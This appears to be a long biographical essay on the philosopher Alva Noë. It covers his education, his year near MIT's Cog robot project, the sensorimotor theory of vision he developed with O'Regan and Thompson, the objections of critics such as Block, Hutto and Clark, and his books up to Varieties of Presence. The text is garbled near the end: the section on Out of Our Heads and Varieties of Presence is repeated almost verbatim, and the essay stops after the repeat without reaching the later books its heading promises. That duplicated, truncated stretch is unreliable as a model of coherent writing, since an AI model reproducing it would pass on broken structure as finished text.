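# Alva Noë: career, books and the path to writing about AI

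## Education and academic posts

Alva Noë (born 1964) is an American philosopher of perception and mind who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Most of his work concerns whether seeing takes place in the brain or is something that a living creature does. Noë holds the second view. In his project statement for a fellowship year in Berlin, included in the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin's *Alva Noë, Ph.D*, he wrote that "perceptual experience is something we do, not something that happens in us."

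Philosophers call this position enactivism. Enactivists think that mind and experience consist in a living creature's active dealings with its surroundings, not just in processing inside its brain. In a line from his first book, reprinted in Cavanna and Nani's *Alva Noë* (2014), Noë grants that experience "depends causally on the brain" but places it in "the active life of the skilful animal". So the dispute is about what experience consists of, not just what it depends on. Similarly, a conversation depends on vocal cords but does not take place in the throat. Dreams and hallucinations are awkward cases for enactivists, because experience seems to continue while the person does very little.

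Noë also defends direct realism, the view that in perception we are aware of things themselves, not of inner images from which we infer them. On this view, someone who looks at a tomato sees the tomato. On the rival view, the tomato produces something in the mind, from which the person infers what is on the table. Because Noë also holds that seeing does not happen wholly inside the skull, the two positions are easy to confuse, but a direct realist could think that it does. Noë was a direct realist first, as his doctoral dissertation shows.

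### Columbia, Oxford and Harvard

Noë earned a BA at Columbia University in 1986, a BPhil at Oxford in 1988 and a PhD at Harvard in 1995, according to the CV that opens *A Love Letter*, his contribution to the Berlin institute's 2007/2008 yearbook. *Alva Noë*, a profile by Arts at MIT (Massachusetts Institute of Technology), dates the BPhil to 1986, the same year as the BA. The 1988 date is more likely because the BPhil is a two-year graduate degree.

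Noë's first publications were about the history of philosophy, not vision science. A UC Irvine Libraries bibliography of his early work lists a 1991 article on whether Kant anticipated Wittgenstein's argument against a private language and a long 1994 article on Wittgenstein and phenomenology, the study of experience as we live it. His dissertation, "Experience and the Mind: An Essay on the Metaphysics of Perception", followed a year later. His adviser was Hilary Putnam, who had done much in the 1960s to launch the idea that mental states are like the functional states of a computer but had since turned against it.

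According to the abstract reprinted in the same bibliography, Noë argues in the dissertation that vision is a noninferential way of finding out what is going on in one's immediate vicinity. He opposes the "Cartesian" view that items of consciousness stand between the perceiver and the world, as evidence stands between a detective and a crime.

Noë begins with what experience is like, arguing that an experience represents things as being a certain way and has the same content as the judgment we would make if we took it at face value. If I see that the door is open, what I see is the same as what I would judge. He rejects the idea that experience also has a purely subjective layer of feeling that concepts cannot capture. He concludes that having an experience takes understanding and is more than passively having sensations. How things are gives us reasons for taking them to be that way, so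 the relation between experience and the world is one of justification, not cause and effect.

Infants and many animals plainly see, but it is hard to believe they have the concepts this view seems to require. A philosopher who wants to keep direct realism and accept that babies see has a reason to look for another kind of understanding, more like skill than judgment.

Noë also responds to two lines of thought that have traditionally led to the idea of inner images. The first is the Causal Theory of Perception, which holds that seeing an object means having an experience that the object causes in the right way. Noë objects that the theory is wrong about where causation comes in and starts from a poor idea of experience. The second is the argument from illusion. According to this argument, when a straight stick looks bent in water, something bent seems to be before the mind, and since the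 stick is not bent, we must be directly aware of something else. Noë holds that how a thing looks, especially its color, is a property of the thing and does not depend on anyone's mind. He could therefore answer that the bent look belongs to the stick in the water, and that a camera would capture it too.

The last part of the dissertation matters most for his later career because he confronts cognitive science there. In the decades before 1995, theories of vision commonly explained seeing as computation. On such a theory, the visual system calculates an object's distance, for instance, by comparing the slightly different images in the two eyes. If that is literally what happens, seeing looks like inference, and direct realism is hard to defend.

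Noë does not reject the theories. He argues that they describe, in abstract terms, processes below the level of the person that causally enable the person to see. The theorist describes these "blind causal processes" *as if* they involved inference and construction. Noë thinks that neither the perceiver nor anyone inside the head draws a conclusion about distance, just as a planet does not solve the equations a physicist may use to describe its orbit. The processes help to explain causally how we come to see, but they are "epistemically irrelevant" because they are not part of our grounds for believing what we see.

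A cognitive scientist could reasonably reply that a visual system, unlike a planet in its orbit, can make mistakes, such as misjudging a distance, and that it is difficult to describe such a mistake without treating the process as representing the world and aiming at accuracy. The abstract does not address this reply. It also makes no claim about whether machines can see or think, since its subject is how to talk about brains. The activity Noë insists on in 1995 is the exercise of understanding, and the abstract does not mention the bodily movement and exploration that appear in his later work.

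### Tufts and the MIT robot

After Harvard, Noë spent 1995–96 as a research associate at the Center for Cognitive Studies at Tufts University. The center's director, Daniel Dennett, was a philosopher who worked closely with scientists and had argued in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that consciousness does not happen in any single place in the brain.

The best evidence for what else Noë did that year is *Alva Noë*, a short notice from September 1996 in the campus newspaper of UC Santa Cruz, his next employer. According to the notice, he had belonged during the past year to a group at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that was trying to build "a conscious humanoid robot". The notice does not name the robot or describe his work on it.

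The robot was probably Cog, though this is an inference. Dennett (1994) wrote in *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot* that he belonged to an MIT team building a humanoid robot of that name in the same laboratory. Bryson (2006), a graduate student on the project from 1993 to 1995, recalled in *The attentional spotlight* that Dennett took a visiting fellow of his, the pain specialist Nikola Grahek, to several of the group's meetings. Inviting Noë, a new research associate, two years later would fit that pattern. An undated MIT AI Lab staff list, *People Working on Cog*, omits Noë, but it also omits Dennett, so it is weak evidence that Noë was not involved.

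Cog was an adult-sized torso with two arms and a head, bolted to a stand at the hips. Each eye had one camera for fine detail and another for a wide view, and together the eyes could fix on about three points a second, compared with four or five for a person. Dennett described the brain as roughly equal to 64 Macintosh II computers wired in parallel. The team, led by the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein, planned to build in a few things, such as face-recognition software, and then put Cog through an artificial infancy instead of programming adult abilities into it. During this infancy it would learn to coordinate hand and eye, protect itself from damage and eventually pick up some language from people willing to spend a few hours with it.

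It is less clear than the Santa Cruz notice suggests that anyone was trying to make Cog conscious. Dennett wrote explicitly that this was not the aim. The team wanted a robot that could deal with people in real time, look after itself and report on its own workings, and Dennett preferred to set the question of consciousness aside while they built it. But Bryson points out that the original 1993 funding proposal had a timetable on which Dennett's own model of consciousness would emerge in Cog by 1996, so the notice's claim was exaggerated but had some basis. By her account, the project never came close to testing Dennett's ideas as the team had hoped.

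The ideas in this laboratory seem close to enactivism, Noë's later philosophy. Brooks believed that human cognition develops through the body's interaction with its surroundings, a theory that MIT News' *Can a robot teach us how people learn?* (1994) reported under the name "embodiment". "Physical grounding is critical," he said in the article. Bodily movement enters Noë's published work in the years after he left Boston.

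But Dennett wanted a body for reasons that an enactivist would find weak. He thought that engineers who skip the work of making a machine cope with the real world tend to overlook the deepest design problems, not that real embodiment supplied any special ingredient of mind. In the same paper he argued that an artificial brain is as possible in principle as an artificial heart, only much harder to make. He also addressed the objection that nothing can really *matter* to a machine. Cog, he argued, would have built-in preferences, would be "bothered" when they were thwarted, and would give observers the same kind of reasons for saying that things mattered to it as a clam or a housefly does. Dennett thought that anyone who called this a mere imitation of caring would have to explain why.

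Noë was therefore closely exposed for a year to a sophisticated case for thinking machines. A staff notice can establish his post and its date, but not whether the robot project gave him the idea that perception is bodily, confirmed a suspicion he already had, or failed to interest him.

### Santa Cruz and Berkeley

Noë was an assistant professor of philosophy at UC Santa Cruz from 1996 to 2003. The notice of his arrival said his work combined traditional philosophy with recent developments in cognitive science and artificial intelligence, though he turned to AI only later. In November 1997 he gave a public lecture there called "Mind and Vision", with the philosopher of consciousness David Chalmers among the presenters. While at Santa Cruz he also co-wrote the papers through which he became known among vision scientists, including the 2001 paper with the psychologist J. Kevin O'Regan.

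*Alva Noë*, a profile by the broadcaster Closer To Truth, lists undated visiting positions at UC Irvine, the Institut Jean-Nicod in Paris, the Oxford Center for Cognitive Neuroscience and the Center for Subjectivity Research in Copenhagen. These covered logic and philosophy of science in Irvine, brain research in Oxford and phenomenology in Copenhagen, an unusual range for a philosopher.

Berkeley hired him as an associate professor in 2003 and promoted him to full professor in 2006. He also joined the university's Institute for Cognitive and Brain Sciences and its Center for New Media.

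Noë held the first of his two Berlin fellowships in 2007–08 at the Wissenschaftskolleg, an institute that gives scholars a year away from teaching. He finished his second book there and started a new project on pictures, consciousness and art. In February 2008 he gave the other fellows a talk on what we see when we look at a picture. In his yearbook piece he wrote, "Thinking isn't something that happens in us, it is something we do." He had in mind the way a child counts on its fingers, or an adult does a sum with pencil and paper. He was writing about people, and was extending to thought what he had until then argued mainly about seeing.

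### New York, Berlin and the chair at Berkeley

Noë spent 2011–12 at the City University of New York (CUNY), where he held a distinguished professorship in philosophy at the Graduate Center. The Center for the Humanities' *Alva Noë*, a Graduate Center profile, describes his Berkeley teaching in the past tense, which suggests the move may have been meant to be permanent. National Public Radio's *Alva Noë*, a biography online by September 2014, has him back at Berkeley and lists the New York post as a former one. In 2012 he won a Guggenheim Fellowship, an American award for mid-career scholars and artists.

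According to the same biography, he had by then also been philosopher-in-residence with The Forsythe Company, a dance company, and had begun a series of performed lectures with the choreographer Deborah Hay. He later worked with several other dance artists.

In 2018 Noë received the Judd/Hume Prize in Advanced Visual Studies, named after the artist Donald Judd and the philosopher David Hume. When the prize began, FAD Magazine (2016) reported that it would award £30,000 a year to an art writer, philosopher or architect, with a two-month residency at the University of Edinburgh.

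The second Berlin fellowship is at the Free University, where Noë has led the research group "Reorganizing Ourselves" as an Einstein Visiting Fellow. He explained the name in *The Choreography of Life*, an October 2022 piece for the funder, the Einstein Foundation. He said that habits let us act effectively but also hold us in place, and that art can loosen them. The project treats both art and philosophy as ways to do this.

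Biographies of Noë give different end dates for the fellowship. On his website, a short biography gives the end of 2024 and a longer one gives 2025. Both are undated, but they mention a book published in June 2023. The Stanford Humanities Center (2025), introducing a lecture by him, gives the end of 2026. Extensions would explain all three dates, and Stanford's is probably the current one.

Noë has also chaired Berkeley's philosophy department. He apparently already held the post before June 2023, since *Alva Noë*, a biography from the Brussels dance school P.A.R.T.S., describes him as chair and lists his June 2023 book as forthcoming. He was still chair on 8 May 2025, when The Stanford Daily's *Berkeley philosopher challenges traditional views of love and consciousness* (2025) covered his Stanford lecture. The position rotates, so he may no longer hold it in late 2026.

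The lecture was about love, which Noë compared to consciousness, suggesting that both are the work of making relationships. In his biography for the event, the Stanford Humanities Center said he was then writing about love, theories of pictures, and AI.

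## Papers written with Evan Thompson and J. Kevin O'Regan

Noë developed the idea that seeing is a bodily skill largely in papers with other researchers, above all Evan Thompson and J. Kevin O'Regan. Thompson is a philosopher who introduced the name "enactive approach" in a 1991 book with the biologist Francisco Varela and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, as Thompson recalls in *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience*. O'Regan is an experimental psychologist who studied theoretical physics in England, moved to Paris in 1975 and wrote his doctorate on eye movements in reading. By 2011 he was directing a perception laboratory in Paris, according to Matyja's *Introduction* (2011), a short piece on O'Regan's work for the journal AVANT.

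### Filling in the blind spot

Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve passes through the back of the eyeball. It covers 5 to 7 degrees of the visual field, about the width of three fingers at arm's length, yet people do not notice a hole there even with one eye closed. One explanation is that the brain fills in the gap with the colors and textures around it. Another is that the brain has no inner picture to complete.

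In 1998 Noë, Thompson and the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa published a long article on whether the brain fills in gaps in vision. It appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints major papers with critics' commentaries and the authors' reply. Noë's fullest later summary of the article is in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (O'Regan and Noë, 2001). According to that summary, the three saw no need for a filling-in mechanism at the blind spot and faulted some of the studies that claimed to have found one. But they accepted that several other studies pointed to brain processes of the kind filling-in would require. In one, experimenters timed how brightness appears to spread across the inside of a disk. In another, researchers found brain cells whose responses kept pace with the disappearance of a hole in a textured pattern at the edge of vision.

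O'Regan and Noë accepted these findings but objected to calling the processes "filling in". A light that flickers fast enough looks steady because the visual system adds up light over short intervals, but nobody thinks the purpose of this is to fill in the darkness between flashes. A neuroscientist could reply that if activity spreads through the brain just as brightness seems to spread across the disk, "filling in" is a fair description. The disagreement is then about what the brain uses the activity for, which the timing studies did not measure.

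O'Regan and Noë even thought the blind spot could help us see. If you feel your face with your hand, your nose may slip between two fingers. It does not seem to vanish, and you learn something about its size. Similarly, when the eye moves and an object falls into the blind spot, the abrupt change in the signal is further evidence that the object is there.

### The sensorimotor theory

The 2001 paper extended this argument to the whole of vision. O'Regan and Noë pointed out that even if scientists found some brain activity that always accompanies seeing, such as neurons firing in step 40 to 70 times a second, we could still ask why it should produce an experience. An inner picture would not explain the experience either, since nobody is inside the head to look at it. They proposed to explain seeing by what the perceiver does.

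O'Regan and Noë asked readers to imagine engineers steering a submersible around the wreck of the *Titanic* when a sea monster scrambles the connections in its control cable. The lights and dials no longer make sense, but the engineers can press buttons, watch what changes and work out which signals come from the cameras and which from the robot arms. They thought the brain is in a similar position. Nothing in a nerve impulse marks it as coming from the eye or the ear, but impulses from the two change in different ways when the body moves. They used the term "sensorimotor contingencies" for the regular ways in which what we sense changes as we or the objects around us move.

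Some contingencies depend on the sense organ. Blinking interrupts sight but not hearing. When we walk forward, the image on the retina expands. When we turn our heads, the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other changes. Other contingencies depend on how objects appear to each sense. We see a bottle from one side at a time, its apparent size depends on distance, and its color shifts with the light. A hand can wrap around most of the bottle at once, and lighting does not affect how it feels. On this account, seeing feels different from touching because we do different things when we see and touch, just as riding a horse feels different from riding a motorcycle because we do different things. No special ingredient in the nerves is needed to explain the difference.

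O'Regan and Noë used a straight line to show how the brain could recognize a shape without having a copy of it. If the eye moves off the line, the pattern on the retina bends and thins out. But if the eye moves along a very long line, the same receptors stay active. This would be true even if the retina were crumpled or the fibers of the optic nerve were in the wrong order. The brain could therefore recognize straightness from how its input changes, or stays the same, as the eye moves.

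A perceiver must also have sensorimotor knowledge, a practical grasp of these contingencies. Most people could not describe how a curved surface's appearance changes as they move past it, but they notice when the usual pattern fails, as it does for a while with new glasses. Finally, to be aware of something, a perceiver must use this grasp in thought and planning. A driver deep in conversation may follow a red car correctly without being aware that it is red. O'Regan and Noë wrote that the same condition would apply to a machine.

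In this theory, the world serves as a kind of outside memory, so we don't need a detailed inner picture. We seem to see everything at once because we can get any detail by moving our eyes. O'Regan and Noë compared this to the light in a refrigerator, which seems to be always on because it is on whenever we check. In one experiment that fits the idea, blind or blindfolded people wore a single light sensor on a finger and heard a beep or felt a vibration whenever the finger pointed at a light. Those who explored this way soon stopped noticing the signals and sensed objects in front of them, even when there was no signal, though sensing that something is there is much less than seeing it.

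Several commentators objected that people also see when they are paralyzed or dreaming. O'Regan and Noë replied that seeing requires knowing what movement would do, not movement itself. They also accepted that brain activity is enough to produce a dream. This makes their position more plausible but less radical than "seeing is a way of acting" suggests. They still expected dreams to be unstable, because a dreamer has no outside world to check, and cited a dream researcher's report that writing on a sign in a dream changes every time the dreamer looks at it.

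### Change blindness

O'Regan helped discover change blindness, the failure to notice a large change in a scene when it coincides with a flicker, a cut or another distraction. In a typical experiment, people look at a picture in which a large object repeatedly moves, changes color or disappears. Normally the change would catch their attention, but the experimenters prevent this by making the whole picture flicker at that moment or by adding a few blotches, like mud splashes on a windshield. Many people then have great difficulty finding the change, although it is obvious once they know what it is. Eye tracking showed that they could miss it even while looking straight at it.

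O'Regan and Noë gave no figures for these experiments, but they did for a related one in which professional pilots landed a flight simulator in poor visibility, using a display that projected flight information onto the windshield. On two approaches, a large jet stood directly ahead on the runway. Two of the eight pilots did not see it either time and landed straight through it. They were incredulous when they later watched a video of the landings.

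The pilots missed an unexpected object rather than a change, but the result bears on the same question. It shows that someone can look directly at a large object without being aware of it. That isn't enough to conclude that people have no detailed inner picture, because the sample was small, most of the pilots apparently saw the jet, and the brains of the two who missed it may still have registered it.

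Commentators raised similar doubts about change blindness. The philosopher Justin Broackes pointed out that someone comparing two drawings on a cereal packet can see everything in both and still miss the difference. People who miss a change may therefore have failed to compare what they saw, rather than failed to see it. The psychologist Peter De Graef and his colleagues cited experiments in which people retained information about objects from one glance to the next, and this information affected later recognition.

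In their reply, O'Regan and Noë agreed that the brain stores such information and that change blindness is open to other explanations. They argued that their theory was still better because it connected many separate findings and because O'Regan's idea of the world as an outside memory had led him to predict change blindness in 1992. The successful prediction is good evidence, but it supports the view that the brain keeps a sparse inner record nearly as well as the view that it keeps no inner picture. Ten years later, when Duch, Nowakowski and Wachowski (2011) interviewed him for AVANT in *What would the robots play?*, O'Regan still said that change blindness supports his idea but does not prove it conclusively.

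### Is seeing a grand illusion?

Results like these led some researchers to call vision a grand illusion, meaning that people wrongly think they see a detailed scene all at once. In his own AVANT interview (Karczmarczyk, Momot and colleagues, 2011, *Poza nasze przewidywania*), Noë said that O'Regan had always liked the idea that visual experience is in some sense illusory and had wanted to say so in drafts of the 2001 paper. Noë's guiding thought was that visual experience is not illusory.

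The published paper follows Noë in arguing that ordinary people rightly take the *world* to be detailed, but do not believe that they have a detailed copy of it in their heads. On this view, only theorists who assume that seeing consists in having such a copy need to explain why it seems to be there.

Dennett, who had directed the center where Noë worked at Tufts, disagreed in a commentary titled "Surprise, surprise". He reported that people laugh and shriek when he shows them how little detail and color they can see at the edges of vision. "Surprise is only possible when it upsets belief," he wrote, so people must have false beliefs about what they see. O'Regan and Noë did not address this argument in their reply.

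People's surprise shows that they expected something else, but it doesn't show what they expected. In daily life, people who wonder what is at the edge of a scene look there and find color and detail. Dennett's demonstration requires them to keep their eyes still, and they could be surprised to lose that access without having believed in an inner picture. But they would still have been mistaken about their own vision. Noë's position is plausible if he means only that ordinary people do not believe in inner pictures, but not if he means that they understand their own vision correctly.

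Noë pursued the dispute by editing *Is the Visual World a Grand Illusion?* (2002), a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* that also appeared as a book. That year he and Thompson also published *Vision and Mind*, an anthology on the philosophy of perception.

### Block and Hutto on sensorimotor knowledge

Ned Block, a philosopher at New York University, thought that O'Regan and Noë had revived behaviorism. Behaviorists hold that two systems are mentally the same if they are disposed to respond to the same inputs with the same outputs. In his commentary on the 2001 paper, Block imagined someone who can distinguish only a few shades of light and dark and is also almost completely paralyzed. So little can change for this person that a programmer could write all the relevant contingencies into a laptop. But the laptop would not have the person's visual experiences. Block concluded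 that experience depends on what goes on between input and output.

O'Regan and Noë answered that experience consists in using one's mastery of the contingencies, not in the contingencies themselves. The laptop has no body, so it cannot be familiar with what moving does to its senses, and it cannot think or pay attention. They compared two people wearing reversing goggles, one who has just put them on and one who has adapted to them. Movement changes the stimulation of their eyes in the same way, but only the adapted wearer has mastered the new pattern, and their experiences differ.

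The goggles example is a good answer to the charge of behaviorism, but the explanation now depends mostly on "mastery". A critic could ask whether mastery is just the right kind of processing in the brain, which would bring O'Regan and Noë closer to Block. In their reply, they said that the brain sorts contingencies into categories and then works with these concepts "as might be done in an expert system or AI device". So in 2001 Noë was willing to explain part of mastery by comparing it to what a computer does.

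In *Knowing what?* (2005), Hutto, a philosopher at the University of Hertfordshire, objected to the same notion from the enactivist side. He agreed that sensorimotor contingencies determine what experiences are like, but thought that O'Regan and Noë kept turning practical knowledge, like knowing how to ride a bicycle, into knowledge of facts. For instance, they wrote that if signals did not change at the blind spot, the brain would have to "conclude" that it was hallucinating. This sounds like the traditional theory they opposed, in which the brain follows rules and manipulates representations. Hutto pointed out that a falling rock conforms to the law of gravity without having mastered it, and that lungs can fail without lacking know-how. He recommended dropping the idea that knowledge mediates perception.

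O'Regan and Noë had insisted in 2001 that sensorimotor knowledge is practical. But in their reply to commentators they also granted that knowledge of the laws "must surely be represented", which supports Hutto's reading. This concession fits poorly with Noë's dissertation, where he treated the visual system's supposed inferences as a way of describing blind causal processes. If O'Regan and Noë accepted Hutto's remedy, they could no longer appeal to a difference in knowledge between the two goggle wearers, and would need another answer to Block.

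### Neural correlates and the comparison with life

Noë and Thompson returned to the role of the brain in their 2004 paper "Are There Neural Correlates of Consciousness?" A neural correlate of consciousness is brain activity that goes with a conscious experience, and many neuroscientists hoped finding it would reveal how the brain produces experience. Noë and Thompson concluded that neuroscience "needs the help of philosophy now more than ever", a line that Karczmarczyk and colleagues quoted to Noë in 2011.

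Thompson later said the main reason for their doubts was that we can always ask why activity in one region of the brain should go with seeing and not with hearing. He thought neuroscientists would do better to study such activity as part of a loop that includes the moving body and its surroundings. This may explain why the senses differ, but not why the loop involves any experience.

O'Regan and Noë had already suggested that consciousness is related to the brain as life is related to the heart. A heartbeat is a reliable sign of human life, but it does not generate life, which is a range of abilities such as growing, eating and reproducing. They later drew opposite conclusions about machines from this comparison with life.

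### The ping-pong robot

In 2001 O'Regan and Noë still shared a view of machines. To explain why perception feels like something, they compared a book in front of you with one in the next room. If you blink or turn your head, your contact with the book in front of you changes, which they called "bodiliness". If that book suddenly moves, it draws your attention, which they called "grabbiness". Neither is true of the book next door. They stressed that their account was functional, meaning that it explains a mental state by what it does, regardless of what it is made of. If such an account is complete, a machine could have experiences.

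The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio objected to O'Regan and Noë's theory using the example of ping-pong robots, which engineers had already built. A good one could use visual input, learn how its movements affect that input and use what it learned to win. It would then meet the theory's conditions, but Clark and Toribio found it implausible that it would have even a modest visual experience. They also accused O'Regan and Noë of "sensorimotor chauvinism", because the theory seemed to imply that a creature whose eyes moved slightly faster than ours would see differently. O'Regan and Noë replied that creatures with very different bodies could have broadly similar, though not identical, experiences.

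In 2011, Noë recalled that their answer about the robot was "yes, absolutely!" and that they would grant it was conscious if it had sensorimotor knowledge. In the printed reply, O'Regan and Noë agreed with Clark and Toribio that the robot as described would not be conscious, because it was "far too simple". It lacked intentions, concepts and language, and its sensorimotor skills were crude compared with an animal's. But they held that a robot able to use such skills thoughtfully and adaptably would have at least primitive visual experiences. Noë had remembered the principle correctly but not their conclusion about this robot. He told Karczmarczyk and colleagues that he had not looked at the text since before it was published.

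By 2011 he had given up the principle too. He explained that he and O'Regan had relied on a common assumption, that a functional account can explain thinking and that only consciousness is puzzling. This let them take sensorimotor knowledge for granted and use it to explain consciousness. Noë had come to think that human thought is just as mysterious as consciousness, and that nobody can explain sensorimotor knowledge without already assuming some consciousness. He said the theory can explain "beautifully" why some processes in a living being are visual and others tactile, but that it cannot do this for robotic equipment.

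Noë credited Varela with first proposing that the problems of mind and life are one, and Thompson with developing the proposal. Thompson argued that knowledge requires an autonomous knower, meaning one that produces and maintains itself. His example was a bacterium swimming toward sugar. Sugar is food only in relation to the bacterium's metabolism, so things can be good or bad for the bacterium. O'Regan and Noë had written in 2001 that a missile guidance system "has mastery over" the contingencies of tracking an airplane. Thompson replied that this knowledge belongs to the observer who describes the missile, because the missile has no self to maintain and so no point of view.

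This explains why a missile might lack something that a bacterium has, but not why the bacterium, or anything else, is conscious. It also does not clearly rule out machines, because Thompson defined autonomy by how a system is organized, and an artificial system that really maintained itself might qualify as autonomous. Noë made a compatible remark in the same interview, that a Dr. Frankenstein would have to make an artificial world as well as an artificial life. His 2011 position is therefore best understood as denying that sensorimotor skill can create a mind in equipment that is not alive, rather than as proving that no one could ever build a conscious being.

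The change was also gradual. Thompson writes that Noë and the philosopher Susan Hurley had already conceded in 2003 that the sensorimotor approach explains why one experience differs from another, but not why there is experience at all. Yet he also cites a paper from about 2005 in which Noë, O'Regan and the philosopher Erik Myin still claimed that it could explain both. Noë later settled on the more modest position and developed it in his books.

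O'Regan kept the functional account and applied it to machines. He told Duch and colleagues that in 1958, at about the age of ten, he was obsessed with building a machine that could think. He argued that "life" and "consciousness" are just words for certain abilities, which come in degrees, so a robot needs nothing special added to be conscious. He expected that once artificial agents could think about their own states, interact with their surroundings and have social lives, people would start calling them conscious, and the agents would say so too. He predicted that humans would receive "a severe lesson in humility" within fifty years. He returned to the idea of a robot that "feels" in a later interview (O'Regan and Erickson-Davis, *On the "feel" of things*).

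A machine could learn to call itself conscious by copying people, so its saying so would be weak evidence that it is. O'Regan's case, however, rests on the machine's abilities, not its testimony. But for Noë, a machine could do everything on O'Regan's list and still have no life in which any of it mattered. O'Regan would want to know what a life adds beyond more abilities, and neither the 2001 paper nor the 2011 interview contains a full answer.

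## The books, from Action in Perception to The Entanglement

Noë has published seven books since 2004, not counting those he edited. The first three are mainly about perception and consciousness, and most of the later ones are about art. He came to think that we have to work to bring a painting or a dance into view, and that ordinary seeing takes a similar kind of work.

### Action in Perception

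In *Action in Perception* (2004), Noë applied the sensorimotor theory to an old puzzle. When we look at a tomato on a table, we can't see its back, but it still looks like a whole tomato and we sense that the back is there. In *Précis of Action In Perception*, Noë (2008) called this the problem of perceptual presence. "Presence" is his word for the way things, including their hidden parts, are there for us because we have the skill to reach them. He told Karczmarczyk and colleagues that he picked the tomato because H. H. Price, J. L. Austin and other philosophers had already made it a standard example, and that he liked its imperfect shape.

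His solution is that the back of the tomato is present because we have access to it. We understand, without having to think about it, that moving our heads slightly would bring more of the back into view. We don't have to make the movement, and a glimpse may be too short for one. We also don't need a picture of the back in our heads.

The same idea let Noë keep the direct realism of his dissertation. A round plate seen at an angle has an elliptical outline. Some philosophers concluded that we are directly aware of something elliptical in the mind, while others denied that the plate looks elliptical in any sense. Noë thought each side was partly right. We see both the plate and how it looks from our position, but its look is a fact about the plate and where we are. Noë wrote that we can make contact with a thing by seeing how it looks, just as we can hold a person by holding their hand.

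If seeing takes skill, someone with working eyes but without that skill should be unable to see. Noë (2006), in *Précis of Action in Perception*, called this "experiential blindness" and looked for real cases. One was S.B., who received corneal grafts after decades of blindness. When the bandages came off, he heard a voice, turned toward it and saw a blur. He worked out that the blur must be a face because he knew that voices come from faces. Noë conceded that a skeptic could blame S.B.'s trouble seeing on abnormal sensations, since years of disuse may stunt the visual system.

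He therefore also relied on experiments with healthy adults who wore distorting goggles. The light reaching their eyes was sharp, but it changed in unfamiliar ways when they moved. One wearer reported that walls slanted toward the road, a truck bent and houses seemed to topple. Wearers who actively explored their surroundings eventually saw things in their correct places again, but the confusion returned when they took the goggles off.

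These experiments are good evidence that how things look depends on what we have learned about movement, but weaker evidence for any kind of blindness. The wearer could tell he was looking at trucks and houses, so he seems to have seen them wrongly rather than not at all. Noë called the blindness only partial.

In an admiring review of *Action in Perception*, Pace (2005) doubted the book's claim that experience is "virtual all the way in". Noë meant that even the front of a tomato is not simply given to us, because we can't attend to every part of it at once. Pace held a cherry tomato far enough away to fit into the sharp center of his vision, and found that its whole surface seemed fully present at a glance.

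Pace's other, more serious objection concerns the Ames room, a misshapen room that looks rectangular from one particular spot. Noë explained the illusion by saying that viewers have the wrong expectations about how the room's look would change if they moved. Pace replied that such expectations seem to require representations inside the perceiver. Access to the world can't explain why the room looks rectangular, because there is no rectangular room to access.

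Ned Block, who had accused O'Regan and Noë of behaviorism, reviewed the book in 2005 and objected more broadly that action may cause experience without being part of it. On this view, moving around in goggles changes the brain, and the changed brain produces the new experience. An enactivist can reply that the brain activity involved in seeing depends so closely on the body and its surroundings that nobody can specify the activity without mentioning them. But we may also have to mention a foot to explain what a footprint is, and the foot is not part of the print. Noë therefore needs a reason beyond the effects of the goggles to count skilled activity as part of the experience.

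### Out of Our Heads and Varieties of Presence

Noë wrote *Out of Our Heads* (2009) for general readers, with a subtitle that begins *Why You Are Not Your Brain*. In it he argues that consciousness is something we do, and that the problem of mind is the problem of life. To explain the connection, he told Karczmarczyk and colleagues that no biologist thinks everything important to an animal's life is inside the animal. How its body is built and how it fits its surroundings both matter. He thought we should understand experience the same way.

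He gave them the example of a building. To get upstairs, we have to climb the stairs, which means moving our bodies in a particular way. Without the building we could not do this and would have no need to, so an account of what people can do there would be wrong if it left the building out. The argument is convincing about what people can do, but Block could accept it and still say that the experience of climbing takes place in the brain.

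Noë repeated the main argument in a later book, *Strange Tools*, and the philosopher Mohan Matthen thought it contained a fallacy. In his review, also titled *Strange Tools*, Matthen accepted that brain events get their meaning from an animal's dealings with its environment, but denied that consciousness must therefore be outside the head. Suppose Matthen stands in a holographic copy of Red Square while someone with an exact duplicate of his brain stands in the real one. They are conscious of different things, but Matthen held that if one of them is conscious, so is the other. An enactivist would dispute that claim, so the example doesn't refute Noë, but it does show that explaining what an experience is about doesn't settle where it happens.

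In *Varieties of Presence* (2012), Noë extended the idea of access beyond seeing. He argued that presence is something we achieve, and that different skills make different things present. He told Karczmarczyk and colleagues that the food on a menu is available to him if he has money in his pocket, and the meaning of a text is available if he can read. He also said that two people may reach for a cup with the same movement, yet we see one taking a drink and the other putting a clean cup away. Noë later proposed in *Concept Pluralism, Direct Perception, and the Fragility of Presence* that concepts and sensorimotor skills are both skills of access.

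This makes the theory more general but less precise, because the more kinds of access Noë counts as presence, the less the word explains about what experience is like. Someone with money can get a meal, but the meal doesn't seem to be there the way the back of a tomato does to someone looking at the front. Noë had avoided this problem in his account of the tomato by saying that seeing requires one particular kind of access, which depends on understanding the effects of movement.

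Noë was also beginning to connect experience with art. Jean-Paul Sartre had worried that we change an experience by reflecting on it, since a reader who starts attending to the act of reading stops following the text. Noë answered that describing experience means describing what we do, not observing something private. He thought we already practice this when we watch a play and have to make sense of it as it unfolds. In the same 2011 interview, he said he was writing a book comparing the task of philosophy with that of art.

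### Out of Our Heads and Varieties of Presence

Noë wrote *Out of Our Heads* (2009), whose subtitle begins *Why You Are Not Your Brain*, for general readers. He argues in it that consciousness is something we do, and that the problem of mind is the problem of life. He explained the connection to Karczmarczyk and colleagues by saying that no biologist thinks everything important to an animal's life is inside the animal. How its body is built and how it fits its surroundings both matter. He thought we should understand experience the same way.

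He gave them the example of a building. To get upstairs, we have to climb the stairs, moving our bodies in a particular way. Without the building we could not do this and would have no need to, so an account of what people can do there has to include the building. The argument is convincing about what people can do, but Block could accept all of it and still say that the experience of climbing takes place in the brain.

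Noë repeated the main argument in a later book, *Strange Tools*, and the philosopher Mohan Matthen thought the argument contained a fallacy. In his review, also titled *Strange Tools*, Matthen accepted that brain events get their meaning from an animal's dealings with its environment, but denied that consciousness must therefore be outside the head. In one example, Matthen stands in a holographic copy of Red Square while someone with an exact duplicate of his brain stands in the real one. They are conscious of different things, but Matthen held that if one of them is conscious, so is the other. An enactivist would dispute that step, so the example doesn't refute Noë, but it does show that a theory of what experience is about doesn't by itself explain where experience happens.

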